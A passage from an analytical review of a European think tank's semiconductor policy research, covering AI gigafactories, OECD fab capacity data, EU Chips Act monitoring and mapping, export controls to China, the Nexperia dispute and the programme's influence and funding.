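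The increase was about 1.3 million tonnes, from a base of 19.2 million. Emissions from SK Hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, rose from 2.3 million to 3.7 million tonnes. If those figures are for 2023 and 2024, as the context suggests, SK Hynix accounts for the entire increase, and the other 28 companies' combined emissions fell slightly. They fell even though Samsung included nitrogen trifluoride for the first time in 2024, which raised its reported total.

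AI could explain SK Hynix's growth, but so could an ordinary recovery after the slump. High-bandwidth memory was only about 5% of the DRAM market in 2024, and Hess and Nowicka accept that conventional DRAM drove most of the demand that year. Company reports for 2025 and 2026 should be a much better test, because sales of high-bandwidth memory have since grown quickly.

### Who would use Europe's AI gigafactories?

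Two newer papers on the use of AI chips contain scenarios and analysis of infrastructure. In *Built for Purpose?*, Hess and Sieker (2025) examined the European Commission's plan for five "AI gigafactories", data centres each with the computing power of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. The Commission wanted companies to train and run the most advanced AI models there, and a €20 billion fund was to cover about a third of the capital costs. Hess and Sieker asked who would use the gigafactories, much as Kleinhans had asked who would buy chips from a 2-nanometre fab.

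They described two ways to fill a gigafactory:

- **Anchor customer.** One or a few AI labs commit to using most of the site. This assumes that Europe has labs with enormous computing needs.
- **Many clients.** Companies, start-ups and universities each use a small part. This assumes that their demand adds up to enough, and that they prefer the gigafactory to a commercial provider.

To judge the first, Hess and Sieker used estimates by the research group Epoch AI of the computing power used to train each model. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. American labs had trained 28 of them, Chinese labs six and Mistral in France two. Chinese labs often keep such figures secret, so the Chinese count is probably too low, but this hardly affects the conclusion about Europe. Hess and Sieker also mapped existing and planned data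 centres with more than 30,000 AI processors. AI labs had built many of the American centres for themselves or were their main customers.

Europe had one plausible anchor customer, Mistral, which had already arranged to use a large site in France. Hess and Sieker therefore preferred the model with many clients, though it would mean giving up the aim of training the most advanced models. Such a gigafactory would have to compete with specialised cloud companies that rent out AI processors, often at low prices. Some of them, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a gigafactory could not rely on being European to attract clients. It would need to offer new users more help with software and training.

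The argument against the anchor model is strong, but the case for the alternative is mostly that no other option remains. Hess and Sieker found little reliable data on how much computing power ordinary companies need, and they did not estimate how much of a gigafactory's capacity would be used. They wanted the Commission to get this information from bidders, through demand forecasts and letters of intent from customers.

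The plan has since grown. In July 2026 the Commission opened a call for up to seven gigafactories with as much as €10 billion of public money, according to Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that Mistral is investing in data centres in Sweden and near Paris. This makes Mistral a less likely customer for the gigafactories.

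Power is another obstacle. In May 2026, Nowicka argued in interface's *From Chips to Grids* that a large AI data centre, which draws 100 to 300 megawatts, is more like a heavy industrial plant than a traditional data centre because it runs near full power for days or weeks. The gigafactories would probably be in this range. Hess and Sieker list a Memphis site with 100,000 H100 equivalents at 150 megawatts of power capacity, and a planned site in Norway at 230 megawatts.

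Nowicka found that grid capacity, waiting times for a connection and energy prices already delay large projects or send them elsewhere, as Euronews (2026) reported. She also criticised European authorities for tracking a data centre's total electricity use and how much of it goes to cooling and other overheads, but not how intensively the AI processors are working. A half-empty gigafactory could therefore look efficient while it holds a grid connection that another company needs.

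### The OECD's map of the world's fabs

At the OECD, Kleinhans again used wafer capacity, as he had in the 2021 fab brief. He and Jha built a database of 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were in production. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have 87% of the world's capacity. The EU, counted as one economy, comes sixth with about 2 million wafers a month, just ahead of Singapore.

Kleinhans and Jha now separate fabs by the type of chip they can make, which is the most useful change since 2021. The table shows current capacity in millions of 8-inch equivalents a month. Logic chips, such as the main processor in a phone, process data. Commodity memory means DRAM plus NAND, the standard chip for long-term storage.

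| Chip type | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | China 6.28 | Taiwan 2.42 | Japan 1.60 |
| Analog | China 3.64 | Taiwan 2.09 | United States 1.90 |
| Logic, 20 nm and above | China 4.23 | Taiwan 2.48 | Japan 1.24 |
| Logic, below 20 nm | Taiwan 1.55 | United States 0.84 | China 0.39 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea 4.58 | China 2.37 | Japan 2.21 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18 | China 0.92 | United States 0.67 |

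The rows don't add up to a country's total. If a fab can make both analog and power chips, Kleinhans and Jha count its full capacity under each, because they don't know how it divides its production. So the figures are upper limits on how much of each type a country could make, and China's large numbers for older chips probably include a lot of double counting.

One fab often can't replace another, largely because they make different types of chip. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is at nodes from 6 to just under 22 nanometres, but most of that capacity makes memory rather than modern processors. Of the 79 fabs that can make commodity memory, more than 88% make nothing else, and 96% of the 48 fabs for advanced logic make only that. Ownership also limits substitution, because integrated device manufacturers normally keep their fabs for their own chips. Foundries, which make chips for other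 companies, have more than half of the capacity only in China and Taiwan.

Fabs for older chips are more flexible. Only about a quarter of those that can make mature logic or analog chips are limited to one type, so most can change their mix when demand shifts. This helps in a shortage but makes it hard to tell whether the world has too much capacity for a given chip. China plans to add capacity for 0.81 million wafers a month of mature logic, three times as much as Japan and Germany together, but some of those fabs could make analog or power chips instead.

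In 2021 Kleinhans had data from IC Insights on capacity by region and node, but not on whether a fab made memory or processors. The OECD database is much more detailed but still relies on commercial data, which it takes from SEMI and TechInsights, another market research firm, and combines with the OECD's own research. Many entries are the providers' estimates, Chinese capacity is probably understated, and the comparison by chip type leaves out 375 fabs with missing data.

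Commercial providers also disagree about basic totals. The IC Insights figures imply a world capacity of about 21 million wafers a month in 2020, while SEMI's total for 2021 was 26.8 million. The industry can't have grown that much in a year, so the two firms must count different things. Europe's shares in the 2021 brief and the OECD paper are therefore not directly comparable, and a small difference between them might not reflect a real change. Outsiders can't check the OECD's list of fabs to resolve the discrepancy, because the OECD's agreements with the data providers allow it to publish only aggregated figures.

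## Advice to governments and standing in chips policy

Three papers that the programme published between June and September 2022 also covered governments' poor data on chips. They were a response to the European Commission's draft of the first Chips Act, under which national authorities would watch the industry for signs of the next shortage. Kleinhans and his co-authors instead wanted chip makers and their customers to do the monitoring, meaning the continuous tracking of supply and demand, while governments did the mapping, a long-term study of who depends on whom.

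### Why companies should do the monitoring

The Commission wanted member states to monitor "early warning indicators", such as unusual price rises, shortages of raw materials and forecasts of demand, and report to a new European Semiconductor Board of national representatives. Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena (2022), in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #1*, doubted that this would work, mainly because companies own the data. To foresee a shortage, officials need figures on stocks, delivery times and how full each fab is. A company has little reason to share these if it gets nothing back and doesn't know which other governments will see them. When the US Department of Commerce asked for such information in 2021, only 44 of the 164 respondents were semiconductor companies.

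Forecasting is hard even for specialists. Kleinhans and colleagues compared analysts' one-year market forecasts with actual sales from 2014 to 2021 and found an average error of about 6%. For 2015, all the analysts predicted growth, but the market shrank. The Commission had planned for nine additional staff to run the entire Chips Act. The comparison with market analysts is less damaging than it looks, because they were forecasting sales for the whole industry. An official can notice that delivery times for one microcontroller have doubled without predicting total sales.

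The better argument is that a government could do little with a warning. Suppose an earthquake stops production of a microcontroller. Whether a washing machine factory has to close depends on how much stock it and its distributors hold, whether another chip would fit, and whether another foundry could make the same one. Usually only the companies know this, and only they can switch supplier or build up stocks.

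Yet in 2020 the carmakers had the data and the incentive, and they still cancelled their orders and ran out of chips. A company also doesn't bear all the losses its stoppage causes elsewhere, so it may hold less stock than a government would like. Kleinhans and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They wanted governments to develop transparency standards with the industry and, potentially, to regulate how companies monitor their supply chains.

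### What governments should do instead

Hess and Kleinhans (2022) explained how mapping would work in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*. Officials would study inputs such as chemicals and machines, the production steps, and the different types of chip. For each market, they would ask how concentrated it is, how hard it is for new companies to enter, and what the technology is used for, including any military use. Answering these questions for the whole industry would take a long time, so a government could start with a market it was about to regulate. One of their examples is the light-sensitive chemicals used in extreme ultraviolet lithography.

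Mapping needs permanent staff and access to commercial databases, but Hess and Kleinhans thought that an update every six months would be enough, because market positions change slowly. The results would help officials who decide on export controls, foreign investments, subsidies and partnerships. Hess and Kleinhans suggested spending tens of millions of euros on mapping, about a thousandth of what governments were prepared to spend on chip subsidies. At that cost, mapping could pay for itself by preventing one bad subsidy, though they gave no example of a decision it would have changed.

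The draft also gave the Commission emergency powers, which Kleinhans and Hess judged ineffective in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #3* (2022). In a declared crisis, the Commission could order subsidised fabs to serve certain customers first (a "priority-rated order") or buy chips on behalf of several countries. But a chip takes four to six months to make, and each design fits only one fab's process. Joint buying works for vaccines because everyone needs the same product, but a car contains about a thousand chips, which differ even between models from the same manufacturer. Kleinhans and Hess saw some promise only in unusual cases, such as a shared reserve of gases that every fab uses.

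They may have dismissed priority orders too quickly. The shortage that began in 2020 lasted more than two years, and a medical device maker facing an eighteen-month wait would have benefited from a priority order that cut it to six.

### What the EU adopted

| | Advice in 2022 | Chips Act (2023) | Proposed Chips Act 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Companies do it | Commission and member states do it, with voluntary company data | Same, plus a data platform for companies and compulsory requests before a crisis |
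| Mapping | A permanent government unit does it | Commission does it | Almost unchanged |
| Companies that use chips | Hold more stock, with regulation if they don't | May have to prove they tried to reduce their risk before a priority order helps them | Commission can make risk-prone sectors hold stock or use several suppliers |
| Emergency powers | Focus on prevention instead | Priority orders and joint buying | Kept |

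Mapping is the most likely case of influence on the EU Chips Act. The first article of the Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46*, mentions only the monitoring of supply. The *Chips Act Compromise Amendments* (January 2023) use the phrase "mapping and monitoring the semiconductor value chain", and the final law has a separate article on strategic mapping. It requires the Commission to study technological characteristics, foreign dependencies and bottlenecks, using public and commercial data first and asking companies only where those data fall short. Hess and Kleinhans had proposed something close to this in July 2022.

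Hess's work could also plausibly have influenced the bill, since by June 2022 she had presented it to the European Parliament's industry committee, which handled the bill. But the Commission's draft already included a "Union risk assessment" of bottlenecks and chokepoints, and legislators could have turned that into mapping without outside help. They also gave the mapping a different purpose. Under the Act, it produces the list of early warning indicators, so it supports the government monitoring that Kleinhans and his colleagues had argued against. The mapping article doesn't create a permanent unit either.

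The rule about proof resembles a footnote in the paper on emergency powers, where Kleinhans and Hess wanted customers to show they had done everything they could to avoid a shortage. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because this is an obvious safeguard for any emergency scheme. One biography of Kleinhans says his work "informed the EU Chips Act". That is probably true in the sense that people working on the law had heard the arguments. The legislative texts can't support a stronger claim, because they don't record who suggested each change.

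The European Commission's evaluation of the Act's first two years, in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), provides better evidence on whether the advice was right. Companies made little use of the official alert system and still relied on commercial networks for early warnings. National authorities thought companies had stayed away because it was unclear what the data was for. The Commission shared few of its results with industry, partly because a warning might set off panic buying. Kleinhans and colleagues had predicted much of this when they complained that information would flow only from companies to governments.

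But the evaluation also gives a reason to doubt their alternative. Only 34% of respondents to the public consultation said they had set up monitoring systems. Not all respondents were companies, so the figure is a rough guide, but it gives little sign that industry had taken over the monitoring.

The European Commission's 2026 proposal moves partly towards the programme's position. Companies would pool their data on a shared platform, which would run stress tests and send them warnings. Once there is a risk of serious disruption, the Commission could require companies outside the platform to answer questions. The Commission's research centre already publishes mapping reports, and an outside contractor has supported the work since September 2025. This is more continuous than the one-off studies that Hess and Kleinhans criticised, though some of the expertise is still outside government.

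### Testimony in Washington

On 9 June 2022, Kleinhans testified by invitation at a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing on supply chains, according to interface's *Testimony at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC)*. In *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022), he proposed judging chip policies by their effects on national security, the resilience of the global supply chain and technological competitiveness. The same policy can do well on one of these and badly on another.

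He used packaging as an example. About 60% of the world's capacity was in China and Taiwan.

- **National security.** Someone who wants to tamper with a chip can do so more easily during packaging than in the fab. This is a reason to move packaging out of China to nearby or allied countries. Moving much of it to the United States would probably be uneconomic.
- **Competitiveness.** Advanced packaging increasingly determines how well a chip performs, so public support could also strengthen domestic companies.
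- **Resilience.** Moving packaging would help only a little, because it was less concentrated geographically than cutting-edge fabrication.

There was a case for supporting packaging, but not mainly as a remedy for shortages. The method helps separate such arguments, but it doesn't settle how much resilience a government should give up for security when the two conflict.

Kleinhans expected China's chip industry to grow whatever the United States did. He leaned towards preferring a Chinese industry that competes in some markets but still needs Western technology over one that is mostly self-reliant but several generations behind. His reason was that a government can only threaten to cut off customers that its companies still have. Even under strict trade rules, he wanted the United States and its allies to maintain "minimal viable cooperation" with Chinese companies, so that some dependence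 remained. He didn't say how much trade that would take or in which products, which makes the idea hard to turn into policy.

### The dispute over export controls

Kleinhans supported controls on technology with clear military uses and accepted that they could badly disrupt the companies they targeted. He worried that broad controls would have three harmful effects. First, suppliers would lose income they needed for research. Equipment makers spent 10–15% of their revenue on research, and design software companies spent more than 30%, while China accounted for over 30% of equipment sales. Second, Chinese customers would start to avoid American suppliers even where sales remained legal, for fear of being cut off later. Third, China would work harder on replacements for whatever it could no longer buy.

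Four months later, the US government introduced wide-ranging restrictions on exports of chips and chip-making technology to China, as described in the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*.

Supporters of tight controls can reply that China would have tried to replace foreign technology anyway. Wessner's *Testimony*, which cites work from August 2025, describes "truly massive public investment" by a state that wants to lead across the value chain. If so, continued sales may not keep China dependent for long, and may only give Chinese companies good machines to use and study until Chinese-made ones are ready. Advanced chips also matter for weapons and AI, so a delay of a few years could be worth a lot of lost revenue.

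Kleinhans feared that suppliers of chip-making equipment would lose their technological lead by selling too little to China, but they could also lose it by selling too much. The European Commission and member states assessed the risk of this equipment technology leaking to other countries. According to the Commission's summary, the main risks were a loss of market share and of Europe's technological lead.

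The OECD capacity data from 2025 fit parts of both arguments. China has about a quarter of Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nanometres, so the controls have not kept it out of advanced manufacturing, but it remains well behind. It leads in older logic chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict. One would expect this pattern if the controls had slowed China down. But Taiwan also had a long head start, and the figures can't show how fast China's capacity would have grown without the controls. They also don't cover the costs to suppliers, which were the main part of Kleinhans's argument.

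### Chinese mature-node chips and Nexperia

Kleinhans also warned the US commission about older chips. Between early 2017 and early 2022, suppliers shipped $94 billion of manufacturing equipment to China, 2.6 times as much as to the United States. None of the equipment shipped to China was for cutting-edge nodes, so China was adding older capacity faster than any other country. He thought it highly likely that other countries would come to rely on it.

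This warning drew on two studies that Kleinhans and John Lee published in 2021 with the Mercator Institute for China Studies. One assessed how competitive Chinese companies were at each step of the value chain. The other covered Europe's dependence on them and, according to a summary by Kleinhans and colleagues, recommended that EU strategy focus on chip design, packaging and constant mapping of dependencies. Kleinhans wrote about older Chinese chips again in 2024, in *Thin Ice*, with Reva Goujon and Laura Gormley.

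The capacity he expected now exists, but capacity is not the same as dependence, since Chinese fabs also supply China's own huge electronics industry.

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 is a more direct test, and it only partly supports the warning. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. The Chinese government held back mature chips and used Europe's dependence on them, but Europe depended on China for packaging, not for fabs.

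The 2021 advice to strengthen packaging therefore looks better than what Kleinhans told the US commission six months later, that moving packaging would do little for resilience. He was thinking about how packaging capacity was spread around the world, but a carmaker that has approved a part from one plant gets little immediate help from spare capacity in Malaysia. He had described the security risk of Chinese packaging as tampering, whereas the problem with Nexperia was that the chips didn't arrive. The case also shows a drawback of preserving interdependence with China, which is that it gives both sides leverage.

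In this case, the European Commission needed to know quickly whether critical sectors were in danger. It set up a task force with experts from eight member states because coordinating all 27 would have been too slow. The Commission did not declare a crisis. Good mapping could have shown in advance that the chips passed through China, but not how many weeks of stock each customer had left. Officials needed to know the stock levels too, which is a reason not to leave monitoring entirely to companies.

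### Reputation, funding and influence

Kleinhans briefed the Dutch parliament on chips in May 2022 and a US commission that advises Congress in June. His briefings to the Bundestag's foreign affairs committee and NATO's parliamentary assembly were about 5G. The US invitation is the most impressive, since the commission could easily have found chip experts in the United States.

Invitations to advise governments do not show that Kleinhans changed their decisions. In November 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. Supply Chain* recommended a new executive-branch office to coordinate work on resilient supply chains. This resembles Kleinhans's call for permanent government capacity, but the office would cover far more than chips, and the commission had also heard from other witnesses. By then the US government had adopted the kind of broad export controls he had warned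 about.

Government bodies in the Netherlands, Finland, Germany and Sweden paid for the papers of 2020 and 2021, which is stronger evidence of demand for the analysis than invitations to speak. The primer came out before the chip shortage had become a major political issue. Governments did not always follow the advice. Germany, for example, offered Intel a subsidy for a cutting-edge fab after Kleinhans had advised against building one.

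The funders had changed by October 2023, when Hess and Kleinhans thanked the Korea Foundation, a South Korean public body, and Mercator, a German foundation, in their study of chip partnerships. SNV described its funding as a mix of foundations, public money and corporate donations.

Some of these funders had a stake in the subject. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and Kleinhans told the US commission that export controls could hurt equipment makers. South Korea has an interest in chip partnerships. The programme also advised governments to spend more on the kind of analysis it produced. None of this shows that funders shaped the conclusions, and the paper on the 2-nanometre fab is good evidence of independence because it opposed a plan that the European Commission and several governments favoured. The papers also name their funders, which helps readers judge for themselves.

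Other European think tanks now do similar work, sometimes with closer ties to the Commission. The French think tank Institut Montaigne leads an 18-month project on chip diplomacy that the Commission began co-funding in 2025, according to the institute's *Europe Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Dialogue*. interface is not among the partners listed in researchportal.be's *CHIPDIPLO*, although Hess and Kleinhans had published a study of the same subject two years earlier. interface may not have applied to take part. The project's consortium also wrote the scenario for a crisis exercise that the Commission held with all 27 member states in November 2025.

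Kleinhans had already left for the OECD by then. His job there is probably the clearest sign of his standing, because he and Jha were mapping the world's fabs for governments, much as he had urged governments to do in 2022.
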